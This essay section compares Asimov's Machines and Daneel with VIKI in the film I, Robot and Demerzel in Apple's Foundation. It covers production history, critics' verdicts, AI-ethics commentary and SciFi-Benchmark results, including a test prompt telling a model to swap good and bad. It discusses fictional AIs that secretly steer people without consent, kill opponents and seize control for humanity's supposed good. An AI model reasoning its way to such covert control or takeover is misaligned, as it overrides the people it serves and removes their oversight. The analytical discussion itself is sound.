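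He told Bald Move that destroying the tanks really frees her, but that can't be the whole explanation. If she had been free when the tanks blew up, she would have had no reason except love to dive under the beam. The device must still have controlled her while the baby lived, and the beam gave her at most an instant of freedom afterwards.

Two adult Cleons are in the room when Demerzel dies. A young Dawn is alive elsewhere, but she has reason to believe he is dead because his nanites have stopped responding. If the device protected individual emperors, she would also have had to consider Day's safety. She protects the baby because it is the only new emperor left, which is consistent with her having killed an earlier Dawn for the sake of the line.

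Demerzel also seems to have no chance of saving the baby. The NS-4 at the river compared two people's odds of survival and left the girl to drown. Demerzel doesn't appear to consider odds at all, and the baby dies with her. Dusk knows she will protect a Cleon child even when that achieves nothing, so he needs only a beam and a baby to kill a robot who has survived for more than 18,000 years.

### One family or all of humanity

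The device does spare Demerzel the uncertainty that destroyed Giskard. She can count the Cleons and check whether the tanks are working, whereas nobody can check whether humanity is safe. She may agonize over Halima or the young emperors she kills, but she usually knows what her programming requires.

That clarity harms other people. The Zeroth Law at least makes a robot take everyone into account, even if it then sacrifices some of them. Under the device, neither Halima nor the people beneath the Star Bridge count at all.

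A robot with such a narrow purpose is also easier to exploit. Dusk's trap would probably have failed against Daneel, who could have judged that humanity needed him more than it needed one child. That makes Daneel harder to destroy but a poor guardian for the child. A robot that followed only the First Law would have tried to save any baby under the beam, whoever its parents were, so Dusk could have trapped it just as easily.

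The family a robot serves can also die out, and the robot then needs something else to do. Demerzel might have returned to guiding humanity, this time with the Prime Radiant to help her, or she might equally have decided to stop serving anyone. Dusk kills her before she can do either, so the one test that could have shown which wishes were her own and which the device imposed never takes place.

### The signal to the Moon and season 4

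After Demerzel's death, the Brazen Head activates in her empty rooms. It exchanges a signal with distant robots and begins a clasp. A map of the galaxy appears, with a line running to a small white ball beside a larger blue one. The next scene is set at a base on Earth's Moon, where Kalle stands beside a metal robot. They know the signal comes from Trantor but not from Demerzel, and they conclude that somebody else is trying to draw them into "the struggle". Goyer says the robots who survived the purge have been living inside the Moon ever since, watching and waiting.

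Demerzel may not be gone for good. Viewers decoded the last blinks of her eye as Morse code for "TRANSFERRED", and TV Obsessive points out that Vorellis had told her she had another resurrection ahead. When Bald Move asked about her surviving head, Goyer replied that he couldn't say. He added that some of the characters who died in the finale are really dead, but didn't name them.

Goyer will not decide which, because he left during production of season 3, partly over the disruption from the Hollywood strikes and partly to spend more time with his family. Most of the palace story in the last three episodes had already been filmed, so Demerzel's death is largely his version. Apple (2025) renewed the series just before the finale, with Ian Goldberg and David Kob in charge. TechRadar's *Foundation season 4 has finally been announced* reported that Goyer remained an executive producer, but according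 to Begeek's *Foundation saison 4* (2026) he wrote no scripts for season 4, and the new team isn't following his overall plan.

Filming is over. Eddy (2026), in *May the Light Never Dim*, reported in September that Lee Pace had just finished work on the season. Pace could return as a grown-up Dawn or in flashbacks, and Eddy thinks the robot beside Kalle looks like Day. Eddy found no release date but expected the season in 2027. Hernández Luján (2026), writing in late November, also gives 2027 for the premiere.

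Goyer had planned to set almost all of a sixth season on Earth and the Moon, with the two factions of robots. Earth would be radioactive, and its remaining people would live much as people did in the Middle Ages. His outline for all eight seasons is about two pages long, and he doesn't know whether his successors use it.

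## What the adaptations changed and why

VIKI and Demerzel both die, though Demerzel may come back. Asimov treated the characters they are based on more gently. The Machines, VIKI's counterparts, are still running the world when his book *I, Robot* ends, and Daneel, Demerzel's counterpart, is worn out but still working when readers last see him.

| | The Machines | Demerzel in the novels | VIKI | Demerzel in the series |
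|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the goal | Their builders, through the First Law, which the Machines widen to humanity | Daneel himself, who works out the Zeroth Law with Giskard | Her builders, through the First Law, which she widens to humanity | Cleon I, through a device in her brain |
| Open or secret control | People know the Machines run the economy, but not that they remove opponents | Secret | Secret until the takeover, then open | Secret from almost everyone except the emperors |
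| Force | Almost none, though a false answer leads to a cave-in | Slight changes to people's minds | Robots that attack and confine people and kill some of them | Killings by hand, hired assassins and the Star Bridge bombing |
| What happens to opponents | They lose jobs or businesses | He outwits them, or gives up his post | The robots lock them in or kill them | She kills them or frames them |
| Consent | People follow instructions willingly but don't know the plan | Seldon and Trevize agree, after Daneel has influenced them | None | None from the public, and Demerzel has no choice either |
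| Does it work? | Yes: no war, famine or unemployment | Partly: the Empire falls, but the dark age should be much shorter | Nobody finds out | The dynasty lasts for centuries, then collapses |
| Who passes judgment | Calvin approves and Byerley is horrified | Seldon accepts him and Trevize approves his project | Calvin, Spooner and Sonny reject her | Halima and one Dusk forgive her, and the last Day tries to free her |

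All four manage people who never knowingly agreed to it, and all four hide this for as long as they can. Asimov's Daneel, who has two identities, may be the most deceitful of them. So the secrecy and the lack of consent come from Asimov. The screenwriters changed what harm the management does and who vouches for it.

### Calvin changes sides

In "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin is the only person who vouches for the Machines, and readers have watched her be right about robots for most of a book. The film's Calvin starts with just as much faith in the Laws but ends up helping to destroy VIKI, so VIKI has to argue for herself. VIKI's argument is close to the one Asimov's Calvin makes for the Machines, but it sounds very different coming from a computer that has just taken over the city than from an old scientist with nothing to gain.

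Asimov's Calvin also asks readers to accept only minimal harm, such as a few demotions. Even she probably wouldn't have called Robertson's murder in the film minimal.

The film also changes the order in which the audience learns things. By the time Calvin explains the Machines' plan, readers already know how well the world economy runs and how small the complaints are. Viewers see NS-5s try to kill Spooner in a tunnel, and later see Robertson's body, before VIKI gives a reason for either.

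The film also shows little of the war and pollution VIKI says she wants to stop, apart from a dried-up Lake Michigan. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the film's Chicago as clean, white and smooth, closer to a utopia than a dystopia. Asimov's Machines created the comfort that people in the story would be afraid to lose, whereas VIKI imposes a curfew on a world that is already comfortable, so viewers see only what she takes away.

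### Demerzel's victims and her captivity

Readers never meet the people whom the Machines push aside, such as Vrasayana and Villafranca, because officials only mention them to Byerley. Viewers of *Foundation* get to know Halima over several episodes before watching Demerzel kill her.

The series also reverses the order in which Asimov shaped the audience's feelings about Demerzel. In *Prelude to Foundation*, Seldon spends the book running from Demerzel, and the fear ends suddenly when Demerzel turns out to be his protector. The series introduces Demerzel as the emperor's quiet attendant, then shows her killing Halima and a young emperor before revealing in the second season that she is a prisoner. By then, many viewers must have made up their minds about her.

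Demerzel's captivity changes what the audience has to judge. Nobody forces Daneel to guard humanity, so a reader has to decide whether he should, and whether he has the right to do it unasked. Cleon I chose Demerzel's goal for her, and she has never been able to undo that choice, so a viewer can be certain that the Genetic Dynasty is a bad thing to protect and still not know how much to blame her.

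### Did helpers become threats?

People who dislike the film often say that it reversed Asimov's twist. A reader commenting on The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* points out that the book and the film share a late revelation, which the book treats as good news and the film treats as bad.

VIKI reasons much as Asimov's Machines do, but she uses violence, brings no visible benefits and finds no human ally. The film doesn't treat every robot with suspicion, however. According to an A.V. Club essay defending the film, robots are both its main antagonists and its victims of bigotry. The old NS-4s in the storage yard behave exactly as Asimov would have wanted.

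Demerzel fits the claim only in part. She does far more harm than VIKI, even counting only the Star Bridge, but the series presents her as someone to pity, and the characters who know her best tend to forgive her.

Demerzel's story doesn't match the Frankenstein complex either, since she can't turn on the man who reprogrammed her and dies shielding one of his clones. Humans do most of the enslaving, so any warning the series contains about powerful machines is at least as much about what a ruler might do with one.

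Cleon I's device keeps Demerzel from looking after humanity as Daneel does, so she also doesn't test the kind of guardian Asimov had in mind. For most of the story, the series has no robot guardian of humanity, so it doesn't argue that one would go wrong in this way. The Robot Wars come closer to such an argument, but Daneel had already voiced much the same doubt in Asimov's novels.

### From *Hardwired* to *I, Robot*

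The film's screenwriter, Jeff Vintar, wrote the murderer first, and Asimov's name came later. So the film didn't start with Asimov's Machines and make them bad, as the claim also implies.

Vintar gave his fullest account in Screenwriter's Utopia's *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT* (2004). In 1995 he sold Disney a script called *Hardwired*, a locked-room mystery in the manner of Agatha Christie, set on one floor of a high-tech building. The hologram of a dead man summons a detective, Del Spooner, who is practically the only human being in the story. Because the suspects are robots, cyborgs, computers and holograms, the killer has to be a machine unless the dead man shot himself, whatever Vintar's opinion of robots.

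Sonny was in the script from the beginning, but VIKI was not, although some accounts put her there. Bullard and Weiss, in *I, Robot Didn’t Actually Start Off as an Isaac Asimov Adaptation* (2023), report that she began as Hector, a computer with a smiley face. They also list Alfred Lanning's death among the elements that survived from *Hardwired*, but the victim probably wasn't named Lanning until later. In Vintar's draft of August 2002, the victim is Dr. Heinrich Hogenmiller. Lanning is the company's head of research, roughly the job Asimov gave him, and he is alive and worried about the share price.

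Disney hired the director Bryan Singer, and the setting moved to a space station to explain why the story was so confined. In the last Disney draft that Vintar saw, a squad of marines had replaced the detective and was heading to the station to destroy a monster. After a few years without progress, 20th Century Fox went looking for a robot film around 1999 and picked up *Hardwired*. Vintar spent a month in Australia with Alex Proyas, and in the spring of 2000 they worked out how to move the mystery into a whole city.

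Fox got the rights to Asimov's *I, Robot* only after that, and asked whether *Hardwired* could become the first in a series of *I, Robot* films. Vintar thought the two were a natural match, since Asimov's robot stories are also small mysteries in which a robot has done something the Laws should prevent and somebody has to work out how. By his account, the conversion took little work. He renamed the company, put in the Three Laws and turned his heroine, a security officer named Flynn, into Susan Calvin. He made her more of an intellectual and the detective less of one to compensate. The scene in which Sonny hides among identical robots came from Asimov's "Little Lost Robot".

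The film gave Calvin's name and profession to the heroine of an existing thriller, whose plot already required her to help catch the machine, so Calvin never really changed sides. Nothing in Vintar's list of borrowings comes from "The Evitable Conflict". VIKI may resemble the Machines mainly because a writer has few ways to make a robot kill under the Three Laws, and putting humanity above the individual is the obvious one.

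Vintar and Proyas liked to describe the film as a prequel to Asimov's stories, but that doesn't fit Calvin very well. The film takes place in 2035 and "The Evitable Conflict" in 2052. A woman who had seen VIKI's robots overrun Chicago would be unlikely to assure the World Co-ordinator 17 years later that he could leave everything to the computers.

### What Hector wanted

The 2002 draft was written after Asimov's Laws were added and before the film took its final shape. Its villain, Hector, is closer to the Machines than VIKI is. Hector forecasts that people will build technology into their bodies and robots will come to think and look like people, until in about 400 years there is no difference between them. As evidence of these two trends, it cites Calvin's artificial arm and Sonny's brain of living tissue, respectively. Hector is programmed to serve the human race and concludes that it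 must keep the human race as it is.

Hector works quietly to stop the merger. It kills Hogenmiller, who built Sonny, and arranges for Sonny to take the blame. It expects the first murder of a human by a robot to feed public hatred of thinking machines, and for a while the plan works, as people protest in the streets and mobs attack robots. Hector is trying to spread the Frankenstein complex, which Asimov wrote his stories against, because frightened people will do most of the work for it. Like the Machines, Hector lets people believe they are acting on their own.

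Hector also picks Spooner for the case because Spooner dislikes technology and will be easy to manipulate. In the finished film, Lanning picks Spooner for nearly the same reason, so the filmmakers moved this scheme from the villain to the victim.

When Spooner and Calvin reach Hector's control room, Hector asks them to stop the shutdown and work with it. Spooner replies that the human race isn't his responsibility and that he is only a cop. Hector asks who is responsible for the future, and Spooner admits he doesn't know. The exchange is more uncomfortable than anything Spooner says to VIKI, and the draft doesn't resolve it. In the last scenes, Hogenmiller's hologram dismisses the forecast as nonsense, but Spooner is still worried.

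The robots do not rise up in this ending. Hector controls the robots that combine into its killing machine, but the ordinary robots in the building still obey the First Law, and they throw themselves at the machine as it chases Spooner and Calvin. Others press against locked glass doors, trying to get out and help. Sonny, who has no Laws and was about to escape, goes back and breaks the glass. A hundred robots then bury Hector's machine and take it apart, so a computer that cares about humanity in general is defeated by robots that care about individual people.

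The filmmakers kept that idea in the short storage yard scene where the old robots defend Spooner. Elsewhere, they linked the NS-5s to the central computer, so the crowd of robots that saved people in the draft becomes an army that locks them up.

### The Will Smith version

Vintar connects the change of scale to money. A world full of robots is expensive to film, and Fox needed a star to justify the expense. Arnold Schwarzenegger had held the lead role for several years, and Smith pursued it when Schwarzenegger's schedule caused delays. When Smith joined, another writer, Akiva Goldsman, came in to reshape the script around him. The number of robots among which Sonny hides rose from about 50 to 1,000, which Vintar called "the Will Smith effect". According to Vintar, Goldsman also raised the stakes from solving a murder or saving a city to "saving the world".

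That is probably where VIKI's takeover comes from, though Vintar doesn't say who wrote it, and he may have written further drafts himself after August 2002. For a hero to save the world, the danger had to be immediate and large. A computer that has killed one scientist and is concerned with the year 2400 doesn't pose that kind of danger, but VIKI's forecast and her robots supply it.

Fox also wanted Hector removed. In 2023, Vintar told Bullard and Weiss that the studio had asked for the change to VIKI and that it "still breaks my heart". He sounded happier in 2004, before he had seen the finished cut, when he said that he liked the shooting script and that Goldsman had added action without altering the essence of the story. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since in 2004 he was talking about Goldsman's work and in 2023 about the studio's decision. He may also have been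 polite in 2004 because the film was about to open.

Proyas became much angrier, later complaining that the studio had micromanaged the film from preparation to editing. He compared the job to running a marathon while people threw chairs in his way. He said he had fought so hard to save small details that he didn't notice he was losing much of what had first excited him, though he enjoyed working with Smith. Den of Geek's *Alex Proyas* describes a lasting rift between him and Fox. None of this shows that he objected to VIKI in particular. The film made about $353 million on a production budget of up to $120 million, so the studio had little reason to regret its choices.

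In publicity for the film, Vintar credited Asimov with being the first to write robots as mechanisms that follow rules, when earlier writers had made them monsters. VIKI also fits that description, because she follows her rules all the way to the takeover. This may be why Vintar could praise Asimov for moving away from robot monsters while promoting a film that has thousands of them.

### What critics have inferred about the film

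Several critics have offered explanations that the filmmakers didn't give, and some hold up better than others. Christianity Today blamed the economics of effects films, saying that studios and audiences now assume a big science fiction film must have shoot-outs and car chases. It contrasted the film with an older, unproduced script by the science fiction writer Harlan Ellison, who modeled it on *Citizen Kane* and followed Susan Calvin from youth to old age. Vintar's account supports almost all of Christianity Today's explanation. He describes years of pressure to cut talk and add action, both in his script and in the material he took from Asimov.

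The wish for a bigger threat can explain the film's ending, and one of the writers talks about that wish. The A.V. Club's essay argues that the then-recent Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the American government's surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, clearly influenced the ending, in which VIKI offers people safety in exchange for freedom. But Vintar doesn't mention the Act when he explains how the story grew, and his draft from ten months after it passed has no curfew and no mass surveillance by the villain. The Act may still have influenced the later rewriting.

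In *Alex Proyas for “I, Robot”*, Fischer calls the film partly an allegory about race and being an outsider. The 2002 draft supports the outsider reading well, since Hogenmiller leaves Sonny a recorded message hoping that the robot will one day be an independent citizen with rights. The racial reading is less certain. Spooner was a detective who distrusted machines years before Smith, who is Black, took the part, so the discomfort of watching him say bigoted things about robots probably comes more from the casting than from the original script.

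Critics and filmmakers also differ over how much of the film comes from Asimov. Screen Daily describes it as loosely based on his nine stories, melded with a "dusted-off spec script" by Vintar. The A.V. Club's essay says Fox clumsily forced the title onto an unrelated screenplay, which is much closer to Vintar's account. The title page of his draft credited both *Hardwired* and Asimov's robot stories as its basis, but the film's closing credits said only that Asimov's book had "suggested" it. According to the essay, the film still honors the spirit of the stories because the solution to the mystery depends on what the words of a rule turn out to mean.

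### One robot, two owners

Fox briefly planned to adapt both Asimov's robot stories and *Foundation*. When Vintar gave his 2004 interview, he was a few days from finishing a script of the *Foundation* trilogy for the studio, as two films that Shekhar Kapur would direct. His next job was adapting the comic book *Y: The Last Man*, with David Goyer as one of the producers. Fox never made its *Foundation*. Roland Emmerich later tried to adapt the books at Columbia, as did Jonathan Nolan at HBO, and Goyer twice turned down offers to make them into a feature film. Skydance eventually made the series for Apple, while Fox kept the rights to the robot stories.

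Asimov wrote his robot stories and his *Foundation* stories separately and joined them decades later, mainly by revealing that Daneel had lived through both under different names. The contracts split the character in two, because the name Demerzel came with the *Foundation* books and the name Daneel came with the robot books. /Film's *How Foundation Finally Got The Rights To Asimov's Robot Stories* quotes Goyer on the document he received at the start, which listed the characters his team could use. They could refer to Demerzel's past in general terms, but they couldn't use Daneel or name certain characters from *I, Robot*.

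According to The Cosmic Circus' *6 Things Learned From The David Goyer ‘Foundation’ Reddit AMA*, Goyer told fans while the first season was running in 2021 that the laws of robotics existed in the series. He hinted that Demerzel might not be keeping them, but said that Daneel belonged to the *I, Robot* package. The Cosmic Circus concluded that viewers would never see that side of Demerzel.

Fox let *Foundation* mention Daneel in season 3 after a chance meeting. Goyer was a producer on *The First Omen*, a horror film Fox released in 2024, and Steve Asbell, the head of the studio, came to the sound mix while he was there. Asbell turned out to be a fan of *Foundation*, so Goyer asked him for a one-time allowance to use the name, and Fox's business affairs department wrote up the permission. Goyer calls it a lucky accident. Without the permission, Demerzel would presumably have died without the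 series ever saying that she had once been Daneel.

Fox's rights kept the name Daneel off the screen, but they didn't require Goyer to make Demerzel a captive, have her kill anyone or bind her to a line of clones, and he could use the laws of robotics from the first season. The rights probably encouraged him to be vague about her past, which /Film quotes him as having planned to be "a little coy" about. For two seasons, viewers who hadn't read the novels saw plenty of the harm she does for the Cleons and very little of the guardian she had been before them. Readers who guessed that she was Daneel already knew that history, so they were probably more forgiving from the start.

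### Goyer's reasons

In a Den of Geek interview about *Foundation*, Goyer says the hardest part was making the story emotional, because the books aren't known for emotion and people watch television for characters. He therefore expressed Asimov's themes through love and the relationships between parents and children.

In the series, Demerzel is mother and servant to the emperors and becomes the lover of one. In Asimov's novel, Demerzel is only Cleon I's minister. Goyer doesn't say that he made her a captive to give the part more feeling, but it is hard to think of a change that would have done so more effectively. Daneel, who is free to choose between people and principles, reasons his way to an answer at length, while Demerzel knows what she would choose but isn't free to choose it.

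The clones, whom Goyer invented, also help the series handle the books' jumps of decades or centuries, which were one reason earlier attempts to adapt them failed. Because the robot doesn't age and the emperors always have the same faces, the series can keep much of its cast across the jumps. The emperors also make the Empire look different from *Star Wars*, which had borrowed so much from Asimov that Goyer felt he was adapting the original of a famous copy. He told Creative Screenwriting's *Faith, Survival & Ingenuity* that he had to take "everything that was old and make it new again".

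In the same interview he describes Asimov as a writer worried by Nazism and nationalism, and history as a cycle in which people repeat their mistakes. He hears today's strongmen repeating the speeches of earlier ones word for word. The series exaggerates this idea with an emperor who has himself cloned for centuries so that nothing will ever change. This also makes a human ruler the worst danger in the Empire. Asimov's Cleon I was fairly harmless, and his clever robot minister seemed to be good for everyone. In the series, any adviser who could restrain the Cleons would be welcome, but Demerzel's programming makes her keep them on the throne, which is much of the horror of her position.

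Goyer told Den of Geek that the series is about what people are willing to sacrifice now for their children and grandchildren, a question he became interested in when he became a father. The Machines answer that question for everyone and don't tell anyone the answer. Unlike parents who knowingly give something up for their children, the people under the Star Bridge had no say in what they gave up.

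### From men to women

Demerzel, a robot who looks like a man in the novels, looks like a woman in the series. Goyer says he made this change, like those to several other characters, because the first *Foundation* book has almost no women who speak and he wanted the cast to resemble the present audience. He asked Asimov's estate first. Responding to objections on Reddit, he added that very little in Asimov's characters required a particular race or gender. That is especially easy to accept about a robot, whose builder chooses its appearance.

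The change has consequences that Goyer doesn't discuss there. Cleon I keeps Demerzel because he desires her, and her power over his successors comes mostly from having mothered them. Asimov's Demerzel ran the empire as a minister, while the show's Demerzel runs it through family and sexual relationships. This fits a little awkwardly with the aim of modernizing Asimov's women, but it makes her captivity much easier to recognize. A man who locks a woman up, tells her he loves her and offers her the galaxy is a familiar figure, and viewers can see what is wrong with him without a theory of robot rights.

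Asimov had already written a female robot with some of the duties of the series' Demerzel. Daneel sends Dors Venabili to protect Seldon, and she becomes Seldon's wife and dies after saving him. The series' Demerzel combines some of Dors's devotion with Daneel's age and power, but she also has a master, which neither of them had.

The character who became VIKI also changed from male to female. Vintar's Hector had a round yellow face and a gentle male voice, while VIKI has a woman's face and voice. Goyer explained his decision at length, but Vintar has said only that the studio wanted Hector replaced. He has not told interviewers whether anyone at Fox specifically wanted a woman.

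## How critics, Asimov's family and AI researchers have judged them

The science fiction magazine *Locus* published a review of *I, Robot* on July 17, 2004, the day after the film opened. In the review, *A.I.: Artificial Incompetence, or, Robots Just Don't Understand*, the critic Gary Westfahl (2004) predicted that Asimov's fans would see the film as "an appalling travesty". He drew mainly on a recurring motto in Asimov's early *Foundation* stories, that violence is the last refuge of the incompetent, and applied it to the filmmakers.

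### Westfahl's case against the film

Westfahl describes Asimov as a pacifist who mostly wrote about people talking until they had reasoned their way out of a problem. He compares the warehouse scene, where Sonny hides among the other NS-5s, with its source, "Little Lost Robot". In the story, Calvin devises one ingenious test after another until the hidden robot gives itself away, whereas in the film Spooner starts shooting. Westfahl thinks the film gets as far from Asimov as it can when Calvin herself shoots down a robot with a machine gun.

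Westfahl doesn't find VIKI original. He traces her to Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots are so anxious to protect people that they oppress them. He describes her to Hollywood executives as a cross between *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about a defense computer that takes over the world, and *The Terminator*. He also compares her to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts because it misreads its instructions. VIKI's voice sinks as she dies, just as HAL's did. Westfahl gives the filmmakers some credit for this parallel and for using *Hansel and Gretel*, which he reads as a clue to the villain as well as to Lanning's breadcrumbs. Because the story has a wicked stepmother, he thinks it points to the computer with a female persona rather than to Robertson.

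Westfahl's sharpest charge is that the screenwriters barely read Asimov. He says that if they had gone beyond a quick look at *I, Robot*, they might have had VIKI justify her actions with the Zeroth Law. This is the weakest part of his review, because VIKI reinterprets the First Law much as the Machines do in the book's last story, which Westfahl never mentions.

He also makes Daneel sound more restrained than he was. He praises Daneel for using the Zeroth Law to withdraw robots from human civilization and let people develop on their own, rather than to become "a new robot Hitler". But Daneel himself stayed behind and kept steering people, including Seldon.

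Westfahl is more convincing when he says the film has an "idiot plot", a term he credits to the writer James Blish for a story that keeps moving only because everyone in it is an idiot. He is a little hard on Lanning, who had reasons for not speaking plainly, but the charge fits VIKI much better. She is supposed to be watching Lanning, and she wants to rule people because she can predict what they will do to themselves. Yet she fails to predict that he will build the one robot who can help destroy her and then arrange his own death inside her building.

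### Murphy's case against the series

Robin Murphy, a roboticist who writes about science fiction, was kinder to the first season of *Foundation*. In *Apple TV+ Foundation*, from Robotics Through Science Fiction, she calls it pretty good as long as viewers don't expect Asimov or his robots. She thinks using an ageless robot to hold together a story that covers centuries is clever.

Murphy's main objection is that Demerzel kills someone, which the First Law forbids. Fans wondered whether Demerzel was following the Zeroth Law. Murphy suspected that the writers had thrown out the Laws, or were being lazy, or both. She says that when a robot seems to harm somebody in Asimov's fiction, the victim turns out not to be human, or the robot turns out not to be a real robot, or something similar.

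Later seasons partly answer Murphy's criticism. The writers had an explanation for Demerzel's killings, Cleon I's device, but they didn't reveal it until season 2, and they didn't introduce the Zeroth Law until season 3. Murphy was therefore wrong that the writers were lazy, but he has a case that the show is unfaithful to Asimov, because Buhlert's objection to the device still stands.

Her account of Asimov's robots is also too simple. In *The Naked Sun*, a murderer gets robots to help by keeping each ignorant of what it is doing. One poisons an arrow and another hands it over. Giskard, by contrast, knowingly lets Earth become radioactive.

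Murphy also disliked the effect of making Demerzel a woman. She says the novels kept readers wondering whether the emperor's adviser was secretly a backstabbing schemer, while the series made her wonder whether Cleon was sleeping with the robot. Season 2 opens with a Cleon doing that, though by the end the writers have made the relationship part of what is wrong with the dynasty.

### What Asimov's family says

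Robyn Asimov, Isaac Asimov's daughter, is an executive producer of *Foundation*, and Apple lists her as one for season 4. When Apple announced the second season in October 2021, she said the series brought her father's philosophy to the screen in ways he never could have, while staying true to his work, and that he would have been proud.

TVLine's *How Isaac Asimov's Daughter Feels About The Foundation Apple TV Series* reports what she told Collider after season 2. She loves the character development, which she says was neither her father's strong suit nor really his interest. He told stories so well that it didn't matter if his characters were a bit flat. She thinks he would have been "very, very impressed" to see them come to life. She and the estate had also welcomed the idea of turning some of the male characters into women. Goyer told Den of Geek that they thought Asimov would have embraced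 it himself.

Asimov's daughter knew him, unlike most of the critics, but she also helps to make the series. None of these remarks deals with Demerzel's killings or the Laws. Westfahl wrote that the family also supported the 2004 film, and suggested that the money it would earn for the estate might be the reason. Because the family supported both works, its approval doesn't show which is faithful to Asimov.

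Asimov himself highly praised Harlan Ellison's unproduced screenplay of *I, Robot*, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

### Is VIKI a fair extension of Asimov?

Some writers think VIKI follows naturally from the books. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) calls the Zeroth Law essentially a doomsday clause, because it lets robots excuse local atrocities in the name of the greater good. On this reading, robots in Asimov's late novels may do the most harm when they obey their laws most closely, and the film shares this idea. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* similarly says that Asimov's robot stories are almost always about robots that follow the rules and still go astray.

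Both are right about the reasoning. Asimov himself wrote about robots that read the First Law too cleverly, and The A.V. Club's essay defended the film on much the same grounds. But Nautilus leaves out the doubt that destroys Giskard and restrains Daneel. VIKI reasons as they do but lacks that doubt, and there would have been no takeover if she had worried about her forecast as much as Giskard worried about his.

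The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits the film with a grasp of Asimov's questions about robots but "very little understanding of his answers", and complains that cynicism and violence have replaced his optimism and pacifism. That seems a fair judgment of VIKI. It is harder to apply to Demerzel, because her device keeps her from giving Asimov's answer. Critics warmed to her as the series restored her past. Inverse's *The Laws of Robotics*, written during season 3, calls for a spin-off about robots in their heyday, with an earlier version of Demerzel as a cop, which is roughly the premise of *The Caves of Steel*.

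### "3 Laws Unsafe"

AI researchers began using the film before its release. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000 to work on AI that would be humane by design. In May 2004 its executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), told supporters in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, about a website campaign tied to the film's release. A call for volunteers, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), said the Three Laws represented a popular view of how to build a moral AI. The institute hoped to continue Asimov's own tradition of exposing their flaws.

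The Singularity Institute launched its "3 Laws Unsafe" site as *I, Robot* opened. Emerson (2004), in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog about the film and the Laws, and a reading list. He said the constraints in *I, Robot* looked extremely dangerous as an approach to moral AI, and contrasted them with the institute's plan to create a mind that was "humane in nature". Boing Boing (2004) reported the launch on opening day.

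The campaign took very little from the film itself. Emerson's announcement doesn't mention VIKI, and the institute had settled on its theme two months before the film came out. The institute wanted the film's publicity and apparently its slogan, since the campaign's name reverses U.S. Robotics' "3 Laws Safe" promise to customers.

Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, set out the main argument in an essay that year. Inside Science reports his view that any set of rules will have conflicts and grey areas, an objection Asimov's readers already knew. His deeper objection was that it is "not so straightforward" to turn a set of statements into a mind that follows or believes them, and he doubted that engineers could do it. The filmmakers skip this difficulty. VIKI and every NS-5 have the Laws in their brains exactly as Lanning wrote them, and the only trouble is how VIKI interprets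 them.

The film still ends up close to the institute's position. Lanning's remedy for the Laws is Sonny, who can fairly be described as a mind that is humane in nature.

### Curfews, junk food and the meaning of harm

Researchers in machine ethics have mostly used VIKI's interpretation of the Laws and ignored the rest of the plot. The journal paper *The three laws of robotics revisited* (2008) states that only the film's interpretation of the Laws matters to its argument, not what the humans and robots do or whether the events could really happen.

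In *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck (2021) says journalists and policymakers often tell him that Asimov has already solved the problem of robot ethics. He and his guest, the robot philosopher Sean Welsh, test the word "harm" on small cases. One greasy burger does little damage, but one every night for 20 years might cause a heart condition. If a household robot stepped in, Welsh thinks people would soon resent being bossed around. Air pollution also harms people, so a robot might refuse to drive its owner's car.

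VIKI is the extreme case in this series. Bartneck says that she interprets harm very broadly, and that she must therefore restrict people's freedom to avoid breaking the First Law.

VIKI's argument for taking over doesn't quite follow. If harm is broad enough to include junk food and exhaust fumes, it should also include being locked indoors by a machine, and certainly being killed. Asimov's Machines counted even hurt pride as harm. VIKI applies the broad definition to what people do to themselves but not to what her robots do to them. If she had applied it consistently, she would have had no reason to take over.

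Welsh, speaking during the Covid pandemic, remarks that many people would say New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, was acting a little like VIKI by making everyone stay at home. He defends Ardern, who had a fairly specific reason, and complains that the filmmakers never explain VIKI's reasoning in any depth. The comparison is useful because it shows that the curfew isn't what makes VIKI a tyrant. New Zealanders could question the evidence, vote Ardern out and expect the restrictions to end, but people under VIKI could not.

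Welsh also describes a milder version of the problem, in which a robot bought to wash clothes and mow the lawn decides it would do more good rescuing children in Africa and charges the trip to its owner's card. Its reasoning may be admirable, but most people would not pay for such a robot. Welsh wants to separate what a robot servant may do from what a robot citizen may do, and doesn't think people are ready for robot government. VIKI crosses this boundary, and nothing in the Laws made humanity's survival someone else's responsibility.

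### How a real model chose in science fiction dilemmas

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested whether an actual AI model would behave like the machines in fiction. They had a language model list 824 works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical choice, including *I, Robot* and *Foundation*. The model then recalled the key moments from memory and turned them into 9,056 questions with several possible answers each.

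Neither VIKI nor Demerzel is in the part of the test that produced the published scores. For that part, three people labelled answers to 51 questions from six other works, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and Asimov's "Runaround", as desirable or not. On the 189 answers where all three agreed, the fictional machines' choices matched human judgment 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time with no rules, and up to 95.8% when the researchers gave it a written list of rules to check the answers against. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, since a model without any had to answer the vaguer question of whether an action was desirable.

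The list that reached 95.8% was Asimov's Three Laws, revised once by the model to fix ethical problems. The researchers also ran a hostile version, telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad.

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
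| Three Laws, revised once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Asimov's laws with a fourth added, evidently the Zeroth | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| 128 rules drawn from science fiction, revised ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

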